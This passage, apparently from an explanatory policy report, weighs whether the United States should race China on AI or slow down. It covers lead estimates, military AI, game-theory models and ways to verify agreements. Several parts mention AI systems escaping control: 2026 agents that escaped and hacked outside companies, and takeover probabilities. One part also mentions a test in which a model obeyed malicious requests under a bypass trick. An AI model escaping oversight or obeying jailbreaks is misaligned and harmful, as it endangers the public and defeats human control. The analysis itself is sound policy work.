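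If the leader works at half pace for the first year, it reaches the level in month 12. The follower still gets there in month 14, when the leader is only 4 months ahead. The slowdown shortens the lead by 12 months, twice as much as in the simple model. This is the best reason to worry about slowing down late, just before AI can do most of the research. But the follower might speed up less than the leader, because AI researchers need chips and China has far fewer chips.

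### How long the present lead would last

If the United States leads by 6 months, Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, and there is no acceleration from AI research, the United States could pause for 4 months or work at half pace for 8 and still be 2 months ahead. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, both periods double. With Raschka's figure of a 3-month lead and no dependence, the United States could pause for only 1 month or work at half pace for 2 to stay 2 months ahead.

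Premise 3 of the China argument is therefore right about a long slowdown by the United States alone, because a year's pause would use up the lead under most of these assumptions. The premise is a much weaker objection to a slowdown of a few months, particularly if the November rule works, and it gives little reason to oppose safety tests that take a few weeks.

All of this assumes that China can't steal American models. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. In the example of the American slowdown to half pace for 8 months, the lead falls from 6 months to 4 after the first 4 months. If China then steals the best American model and can build on it immediately, the lead drops to zero, and China is 2 months ahead by the end of the slowdown.

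A real thief would gain less, because it would need many chips to run the model and couldn't learn from the weights alone how to train a successor. But theft could still shrink the lead more in a day than months of careful pacing would, and models become more valuable to steal if companies keep their strongest ones unreleased while they make them safe. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories locked down so that the country could win a race. A government that wanted to slow down would need the same protection before the slowdown began.

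## Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing

If the United States paused for a year while China kept working, a six-month American lead could become a six-month Chinese one. Premise 4 of the China argument is that this would be worse than the danger America would avoid by pausing. Dario Amodei, who wants to slow down, agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In his September essay, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and, if they avoided that, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

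### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible worlds in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. Which one comes about depends mainly on whether Washington tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models.

| | Wide American lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 12 to 24 months behind | A few months behind |
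| Hacking | American defenders use the best models to secure their systems first | Chinese military hackers have access to infrastructure in most countries |
| World market | Most countries run on American AI | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Rules and norms | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments help to shape them |

China doesn't take the lead in either of the paper's scenarios. The paper's introduction warns that Chinese companies could overtake American ones, but in the neck-and-neck scenario they stay slightly behind and compensate with faster adoption and lower prices. By current estimates, the gap in December 2026 is already closer to neck and neck than to a wide American lead. The scenarios are therefore mostly an argument for widening that lead. Judging what China might do with a lead requires tracing how having the better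 model could cause each feared harm.

### From better models to harm

The military fear is mainly about the speed of research. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers working on weapons and making a century of military progress in less than a decade. The leader would then have weapons that its rivals could not counter, giving it what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, one that no rival can resist. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army was about as large as the American-led coalition's, yet its technology was 20 to 30 years older, and the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31.

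Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a more specific route. AI designs better drones, speeds up their manufacture and makes them harder to jam. Each drone flies itself, while a more powerful AI coordinates millions or billions of them. Another AI advises the government on strategy, as a "virtual Bismarck".

**Cyberattacks** need no new factories, so they could come sooner. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the flaws to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed them. A lead matters here because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. But the advantage shrinks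 once defenders have a comparable model, and Amodei thinks defenders in this field have some hope of keeping up with attackers unless one side's AI is much stronger.

The argument about **repression** is that autocrats need police, soldiers and informers, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could make them less dependent on these people. A powerful AI could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so openly. Aschenbrenner adds that robotic police would never join a revolt. There is more evidence for this fear than for the others, because Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang.

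However, the Chinese government's ability to use AI to repress its own citizens hardly depends on who leads. A government doesn't need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages, and Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the "default outcome" within China. Racing would not let the US prevent this, so it is a weak argument against an American slowdown.

Much the same is true of the **export of authoritarian tools**. Anthropic says that Chinese surveillance technology has already helped other autocrats stifle dissent. In its neck-and-neck scenario, Huawei and Alibaba also build data centres around the world and run cheap, second-rate models on them, and Beijing gains influence over the countries that come to depend on them. Price matters more than capability in that scenario, so slowing the training of frontier models would help China here mainly if it made American products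 less attractive to these customers.

The worst possibility is that power becomes permanent. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leading country may pull further ahead until nobody can catch up. Obedient machines could also end the coups and popular revolts that have threatened dictators. Amodei adds that even if no country wins outright, the world could split into spheres in which each ruler is safe from the people. Only a permanent Chinese lead would be comparable to an AI catastrophe, because people could not recover from either.

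### What the Chinese military is doing with AI

Xi Jinping wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035 and to become "world-class" by mid-century, according to Stokes's (2024) congressional testimony. Chinese doctrine describes three overlapping stages of modernisation. Mechanisation brings modern machinery, informatisation adds networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI. The PLA hopes to win by paralysing an enemy, so it wants AI to combine data from satellites, ships and drones, find weak points such as communications links and command posts, and help commanders strike them quickly. Bresnick (2024) noted in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentised warfare and kept its definitions vague on purpose.

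CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two each, so the work is spread well beyond a few state arms makers.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Among other things, the PLA asked for:

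- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- software that identifies submarines from sonar data
- a deepfake system that collects video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages
- software that predicts social unrest from news and social media
- portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet

Some requests were for DeepSeek's models, and some for advanced American chips. Many of the others were aimed at American strengths, particularly submarines and satellites. The PLA also wants AI to help with decisions because it doubts its officers' judgement.

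Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests prototypes. The researchers found no requests for a major weapons system, though they had no access to classified documents. They also could not tell whether the PLA ended up with anything that worked. China's September 2025 parade prominently featured unmanned vehicles, drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, but the parade does not show whether the requests led to working systems.

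Anthropic claims more than this evidence shows. It writes that the PLA is already buying DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that an authoritarian government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". The records support the claim of strong interest but give less support to the claim about speed, since the PLA usually gives its suppliers several months to build a small prototype.

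Chinese experts have been fairly frank about the obstacles. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, of which 59 discussed barriers to using it. Most of the experts thought that the United States was ahead. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and exercises are a poor substitute. Some military records were still on paper. The experts also complained of inferior sensors, networks open to attack, weak testing, and AI whose decisions nobody could explain. Some feared that losing control of such systems could escalate a conflict. (Trump and Xi have since reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions.)

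Nearly all of these articles were published before ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of which problems are hard than of where the PLA stands now. Newer models have probably made it easier to translate documents and combine data, but they don't provide combat experience or make sonar more sensitive.

Probasco and colleagues warn that America's lead in AI models doesn't mean its military will use AI better than the PLA will. Their point would also apply to a Chinese lead, because China would still have to turn its models into working weapons with the officers, sensors and networks it already has.

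### Whether a lead of months would bring dominance

Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but complains that people who warn about a Chinese "lead" rarely say in what, by how much or for how long. China could be ahead in robots while America is ahead in mathematics, and either lead could disappear with the next release. The gap that matters is one that changes what one country can do to the other, for example by allowing cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or recover from.

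On Aschenbrenner's own figures, a Chinese lead of a few months would be worrying but not decisive. If AI produces a century of military progress in a decade, each year of lead is worth ten years of ordinary progress. A two-year lead would then equal 20 years, the lower end of the gap he gives for the Gulf War, but a six-month lead would equal only five years and a three-month lead two and a half. Armies with equipment a few years older than their enemies' have often fought well.

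He replies that the figures could be far too low for the months that matter most. In a very fast "intelligence explosion", a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI well beyond it. The leader might not need to build an arsenal if its AI could shut down a rival's forces by hacking. Amodei has a similar worry about a runaway advantage, which is why he wants no authoritarian country to be the first with AI that builds its own successors.

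If AI research does speed up like this, China's shortage of chips should make a lead hard to keep. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms and so a more durable lead. If America fell slightly behind during a slowdown, it could return to full speed with several times as many chips as China. This is a good reason to doubt that a brief Chinese lead would become permanent. This argument would fail if America noticed too late, or if China used the first weeks of its lead to cripple American data centres.

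### Factories, nuclear weapons and intentions

Bauschard points out that turning a better model into drones still requires people to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished equipment to the battlefield. This weakens the idea that the best model decides everything, but it isn't very reassuring about China. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that in a decade China had added electricity capacity roughly equal to the United States' total. If industry is the bottleneck, China may be better placed than America to exploit an equally long lead.

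Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle to conquest, since a country facing defeat by drones could threaten to use them. Amodei answers that AI might find the submarines that carry the missiles, manipulate the people who operate them, or attack the satellites that detect a launch. An aggressor might also advance through surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment for a nuclear response. He admits that these things may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so. The same reasoning supports slowing down equally well, because nobody can be sure that developers will keep control of AI if they hurry, and the stakes of losing control are at least as high.

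A government that represses its own people won't necessarily try to conquer other countries. Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and that they might leave other countries alone even if they had superintelligence. He thinks the history of dictatorships makes it unwise to count on that, and he cites Beijing's threats against Taiwan. Those threats are reason enough to expect China to use a military advantage somewhere, but they are much weaker evidence that it would try to rule the United States or Europe.

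### The dangers of American control

Amodei also worries about AI in American hands. His list of who might use it to seize or abuse power has the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. Democracies normally rely on soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders, but a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. The law may not help much either. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution, and AI could use the recordings to work out citizens' loyalties.

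He proposes arming democracies with AI, within limits. He would forbid them to use it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda, and would require that more than a few people control autonomous weapons. Critics have noted that Anthropic gains from arming democracies, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* mentions the company's $200 million Pentagon contract. Most of the limits would need laws that don't exist yet.

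Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, but he defends American leadership because democracies can correct their mistakes and let people with very different values live together. This argument is strong as long as elections and courts survive AI. It also implies that the harm of a Chinese lead should be measured against a world in which America leads, including the dangers of that world. Comparing a Chinese lead with a world in which nobody abuses AI overstates the harm.

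### Accidents and wars that racing could cause

Winning the AI race is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built, because an AI that escaped control would harm the winner as well as the loser. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate among themselves because a loss of control, or a disease engineered with AI, would hurt countries inside and outside the coalition.

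Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when the subject is China. This is a little unfair, because in the sentence Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that they would be dangerous even if they didn't.

This is also the best reply to Ryan. If a catastrophe would threaten everyone no matter who caused it, the most careful developer should be in front, and Anthropic thinks that developer is more likely to be American. It says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and it cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test shows that the Chinese model was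 easier to misuse, but neither figure is much evidence of which country's developers are more likely to lose control of an AI. The agents that escaped and hacked outside companies in 2026 belonged to OpenAI.

Anthropic also argues that a close race leads companies to skip tests and governments to put off rules. It concludes that America should pull further ahead. The same observation also supports slowing down together, since rivals who have agreed on a pace have less reason to skip tests.

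If America pulls ahead, it risks a security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, another sees preparations for an attack, and both end up less safe. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before it was too late. Aschenbrenner also expected China to be tempted to strike first. He proposed waiting until America was clearly going to win, then offering China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But Beijing would have to trust a promise that America could by then break at will. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay, reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), suggests that even a plan to slow down looks hostile when it comes with tighter chip controls.

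A war over AI would be a risk of racing, just as loss of control is, so both count against racing in a comparison with a Chinese lead.

### The break-even point

Slowing down is the better choice when the expected gain in safety exceeds the expected harm from making a Chinese lead more likely. If slowing down lowers the probability of a catastrophe by s and raises the probability of a Chinese lead by q, this requires a catastrophe to be more than q / s times as bad as a Chinese lead.

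Suppose that slowing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7% and raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 25%. These numbers are invented. Then s is 3 percentage points, q is 15, and slowing wins only if a catastrophe is more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Small changes to the inputs move that threshold a long way:

| Case | Fall in chance of catastrophe | Rise in chance of a Chinese lead | Slowing wins if catastrophe is more than |
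|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3 points | 15 points | 5 times as bad |
| A short slowdown that keeps most of the lead | 2 points | 4 points | 2 times as bad |
| Developers make better use of the time | 6 points | 15 points | 2.5 times as bad |
| Chinese laboratories cause most of the danger | 1 point | 15 points | 15 times as bad |

Even if the catastrophe is human extinction, whether it is five times as bad as a Chinese lead depends on what the lead turns into. Suppose that permanent Chinese domination would be half as bad as the catastrophe, and that a lead which doesn't end in domination does no harm. In the starting example, slowing down is then the better choice if a Chinese lead has less than a 40% chance of ending in domination. Aschenbrenner, who expects a lead of a year or two to bring complete dominance, would put the chance far above 40% and keep racing. Someone who puts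 it at 10% would slow down.

The catastrophe needs a definition too. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Permanent domination by any government would be worse than that. But he expects the possible damage to keep growing as models improve, and the other writers here who favour an American lead also take the danger of human self-destruction seriously. They disagree with supporters of a slowdown mostly about the other three inputs:

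| Input | Reasons to race | Reasons to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of a Chinese lead (q) | China is close behind and would keep going | A short slowdown uses up only part of the lead, and export controls can protect the rest |
| How bad a Chinese lead would be (L) | Even a short lead could become permanent | Most leads would be temporary, and American dominance has dangers too |
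| Fall in the chance of catastrophe (s) | Less careful Chinese developers would take over the frontier | Researchers could use the time to make AI safer, and a slower race is less likely to start a war |

Suppose that slowing cuts the risk of catastrophe from American laboratories by 6 percentage points but makes a Chinese lead 15 points more likely. If a Chinese lead adds 20 points to the risk because Chinese laboratories are careless, slowing adds back 0.15 × 20 = 3 points, leaving a net reduction of 3 points, as in the starting example. If a Chinese lead adds 40 points, it cancels the whole reduction, and slowing alone is a mistake however bad the catastrophe would be. Better evidence about safety practices in Chinese laboratories could therefore change the answer more than another estimate of the gap.

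Researchers can measure how far China is behind, which helps them estimate q, but nobody has a comparable measurement for s or L. On current evidence, premise 4 is plausible for a long American pause that would give China a lasting lead just as AI begins to improve itself. It is weak for a slowdown that leaves America in front, because q is then small and most of the feared harms either don't arise or would arise anyway.

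Amodei takes roughly this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable but wants developers to slow down enough to stay safe. In September he had written that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, though he gave no figure. A six-month lead is too short to provide that extra time. America would first need a lead of something like the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's better scenario, or China would have to slow down as well.

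## Whether the two countries could slow down together

A slowdown of a year or two would outlast America's lead unless China slowed down too, and premise 5 of the China argument is that no agreement could make that happen. Vice President JD Vance sounded less certain when asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, because if America took a pause, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on checking AI agreements, quotes his answer in a footnote.

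### Two versions of the same choice

Suppose America and China can each slow down or race. The table ranks the four outcomes from America's point of view, with 4 as the best, under two assumptions.

| America | China | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Slows | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, America does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China slows, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. If China has the same preferences, both countries race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both slowed. In July 2026, Axios applied the term to the AI laboratories.

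The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, America does best to slow if China slows and to race if China races. Slowing together and racing together are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects of the other. If America thinks China will slow with probability x, its expected payoff is 4x + (1 − x) from slowing and 3x + 2(1 − x) from racing, so slowing is better when x is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for America however likely China is to slow.

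The two columns differ only in whether winning alone is better than slowing together, which depends largely on how dangerous the winner's own AI would be. In another invented example, a safe victory is worth 10, slowing together is worth 7 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If p is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, winning alone is worth 10(1 − p), which is better than slowing together only if p is below 30%. A government that raises its estimate of the risk from 10% to 40% therefore moves from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, even if it trusts its rival no more than before.

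Evidence of danger therefore matters for diplomacy. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion between two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, Singer says he thinks Beijing may stop refusing to slow down once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. But for the two countries to slow down together, both governments have to see the danger. If only Beijing thinks they are in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, it should still expect Washington to race, and so should race itself.

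Some people doubt that the pressure to race is as strong as the industry says. The AI Impacts blog points out that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all call AI a huge risk, and asks what would stop them if they agreed to pause together. It acknowledges that they would also need Xi Jinping, but asks whether reason or incentives really couldn't persuade him. This is a fair challenge to the four, who could easily talk to each other, but it applies less to Xi, who may not share their estimate of the risk.

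### What models of a race predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how much safety developers would give up in a race to build AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and if it isn't safe, everyone gets nothing. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much a team minds a rival winning.

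If two teams know each other's skill and the leader, ahead by Δ, chooses safety level s, the follower can accept defeat or overtake. Accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning this way is worth about s − Δ. The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ / e, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ / e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the race has a 40% chance of ending in disaster. At full enmity, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

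Anthropic's case for widening the American lead fits this result, since a bigger lead (Δ) allows more caution. But doubling enmity reduces the leader's safety as much as halving its lead, so measures that widen the lead by antagonising the follower could produce no net gain in safety.

More teams also tend to make the race more dangerous, and so, surprisingly, does more information. Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is at its maximum, and neither of two teams knows its own skill or the other's. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. The gap between their skills averages one third, and if both teams know both skills, two thirds of races end in disaster, because teams that know they are close cut their precautions most. Adding a third team to the uninformed race also raises the share of disasters to two thirds, because each team lowers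 its safety level to one third.

That result complicates the case for inspections, because an inspector who counts a country's chips also reveals how far along it is in the race. However, the model describes a race in which the teams have no way to bind themselves to an agreement, which is the situation a deal would replace.

People who want America to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that these assumptions are reasons not to race. A rival that expects to end up at the winner's mercy has reason to attack before the race ends. A system able to defeat a great power would also be very hard to control, and the few people controlling it might no longer need to obey courts or voters. Winning alone is then worse than mutual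 restraint, so the two countries face what Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of the stag hunt.

This argument works well against someone like Aschenbrenner, who holds both assumptions. It is weaker against a politician who sees AI as an important industry and doubts that it will enable conquest or escape human control, because racing alone still seems to be worth the 4 in the first column. The argument about control also has a gap, since a weapon can be decisive and still obedient. The danger of losing control therefore needs its own evidence, which the incidents of 2026 partly provide.

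### What the AI companies' leaders and staff propose

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 makes the smallest request. According to Willison, its signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune.

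Most of the China argument doesn't apply to the letter, because its only request is for those tools. Building a tool for checking data centres doesn't reduce America's lead, and the tool would be useful even if Beijing never agreed to anything. As a next step, the think tank IFP suggests that Washington could use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

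The three steps in Amodei's September essay go further, and each needs more cooperation than the one before:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team roughly the access of an employee, so that it can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
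3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff, and says they are the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Nobody has proposed a way for American evaluators to work inside DeepSeek.

The first two steps leave China out, so Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows. The journalist Alex Shultz quotes this condition in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) and objects that a company founder is inflaming relations with the country America most needs to work with. Shultz also reports that in a television interview Amodei would grant that only one treaty was likely, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban is easier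 to agree on because neither government gains much from terrorists having better pathogens, so each prefers to comply even if the other cheats. If that is the most the two governments could sign, the third step would do almost nothing to slow frontier training.

The sequel of 30 November restates the third step as coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". It also proposes a law that would make companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, six weeks is "very substantial"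 when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of two or three days from the group's model, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic kept its research going, so the later run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

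Waiting periods do better in the same model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day rule would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer rule is based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If only American companies observed the longer rule, it might use up about a third of a six-month lead by the first milestone.

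In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's answer to the China argument, which is that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's second essay backs three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei seems to expect that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, but Lifland's group thinks that would take many years, longer than any plausible American lead.

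*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that, a week after rejecting a pause in the sequel, Amodei said he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are consistent if he had thought a pause infeasible mainly because it would be hard to verify and China was unlikely to agree.

### Offers and threats

Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions and also get an agreement. The law professor Peter Salib would make the restrictions negotiable. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that Washington threaten to throttle Chinese AI and offer relief in exchange for Chinese pacing.

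The payoffs show why a threat might help. In either version of the game, mutual racing is worth 2. If a deal that fixed China in second place were worth only 1.5 to Beijing, Beijing would refuse it and keep racing. America could lower the value of racing to 1 by throttling, or raise the value of the deal above 2 by promising to stop. Salib's plan does both. Export controls would then be useful even if they never decided who wins, because America could give them up in exchange for concessions.

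The plan depends on Beijing believing two things that are in tension: that Washington can hold Chinese AI back, and that it will stop once China complies. Chinese leaders have heard for years that the controls protect national security, so they might doubt that any president would lift them. Throttling Chinese AI before a deal could also increase what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity. And once China had received better chips, it would be harder to throttle again if it cheated.

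**Plan A**, which the AI Futures Project proposed in mid-2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts international coordination ahead of serious domestic regulation. The project has since said that starting with domestic regulation may be more practical. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out ways to do so, such as requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. If China began to catch up dangerously, America could speed up again.

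The project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. If the lead is six months, then d, the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress in the earlier model of a slowdown, would be about one half. The estimate is only a judgement, but it comes from people who have no wish to play down the risks.

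To illustrate how much an extra year might help, the project supposes that full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that careful pacing that keeps America ahead of China reduces this to about 40%. Someone who believed roughly these numbers would still find 40% too high. An international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time. Under Plan A, all AI research would become public, and engineers would refit data centres so that they could run existing models but not train new ones.

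A long agreement would also leave huge numbers of chips not being used for research. If it collapsed, both countries could suddenly use those chips to speed up AI development. The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" so that neither side could gain from a breakdown by doing this.

Lifland would begin with an American pause, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate hard. If China were determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. If the situation is a stag hunt, this is a sensible opening move, because China would want to slow down too if it saw America doing so. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the pause to catch up, and America would lose part of its lead before it abandoned the pause.

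*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who had opposed a pause in 2023, relies on the threat of sabotage. It argues that a state which saw its rival making a bid for AI dominance would disable the project, first by covert hacking and as a last resort by bombing the rival's data centres. No state would make the bid because each would expect this response. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires no signed agreement, and China's distrust of America helps make it work.

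Relying on the threat of sabotage is also risky, because governments would have to guess when a rival's training run had become a bid for dominance, and they might guess wrong. A nuclear launch, by contrast, is unmistakable. If most of the advance came from better algorithms inside a secure building, a rival might see nothing until it was too late. An agreed rule that both sides could check would reduce the guessing, so the threat of sabotage is probably more useful as a reason to sign an agreement than as a substitute for one.

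Britain has proposed a milder agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so neither would have to join a group led by the other. None of the four subjects would slow training directly, but shared incident reports could give both governments the same evidence of danger. Without that evidence, they may never agree on which game describes their situation.

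### What inspectors could check

Any of these agreements would need verification, unless it relied on threats alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide the job in two. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared use of AI chips is what it says it is, and they must make sure that it has no large undeclared use. They describe six largely separate methods:

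| Method | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but a government could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | A device approved by both sides copies data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Needs more design and testing, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
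| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check whether the declared work adds up to the computing the site has done | Has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations, with protection and rewards | Ready now, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Fairly simple, with precedents, but some people lie well |
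| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and intercepted messages find hidden sites and projects | In use already, but hard to show to a third party |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way round every obstacle they identified, and they think governments could eventually be confident in the results. But they expect that determined cheats could evade the first three methods until engineers make substantial progress. Leicht and Singer still called the science "nascent" in September 2026.

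Chips are the best starting point for verification because frontier training needs thousands of them for months. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assesses several ways to find out where they are. On-site inspections are established but invasive. It is slightly less intrusive for an auditor to remotely direct someone with a camera through the building. Inspectors could also demand at short notice that an owner send back particular chips. If an owner had secretly passed on 100 of its 1,000 chips and inspectors recalled 20 at random, they would have about an 88% chance of requesting at least one missing chip.

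The least intrusive method times a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A delayed reply could make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method is still new. Its proposers want to use it first for export controls and say that later AI agreements could use the same tools, though Beijing may be slow to welcome a technique that America developed to police Chinese buyers.

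Inspectors could know where AI chips are and still not know what they are being used for. In the 1980s, inspectors could watch American and Soviet crews destroy missiles, which have only one purpose, but the same rack of AI chips can run a chatbot in the morning and train its successor in the afternoon. The paper that quotes Vance proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, for the cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would record everything going in and out in a form that both sides could check later, without either having to trust processors made by the other.

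Distrust of each other's hardware is a large part of the problem. Chinese inspectors would suspect a security feature that an American company built into its chips, and American inspectors would suspect one built by Huawei. Inspectors would also need to confirm what a model was without being able to steal it. Companies are easier to check than governments, which can interfere with the supply chain or seal off a building. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough for an American law but not for a treaty.

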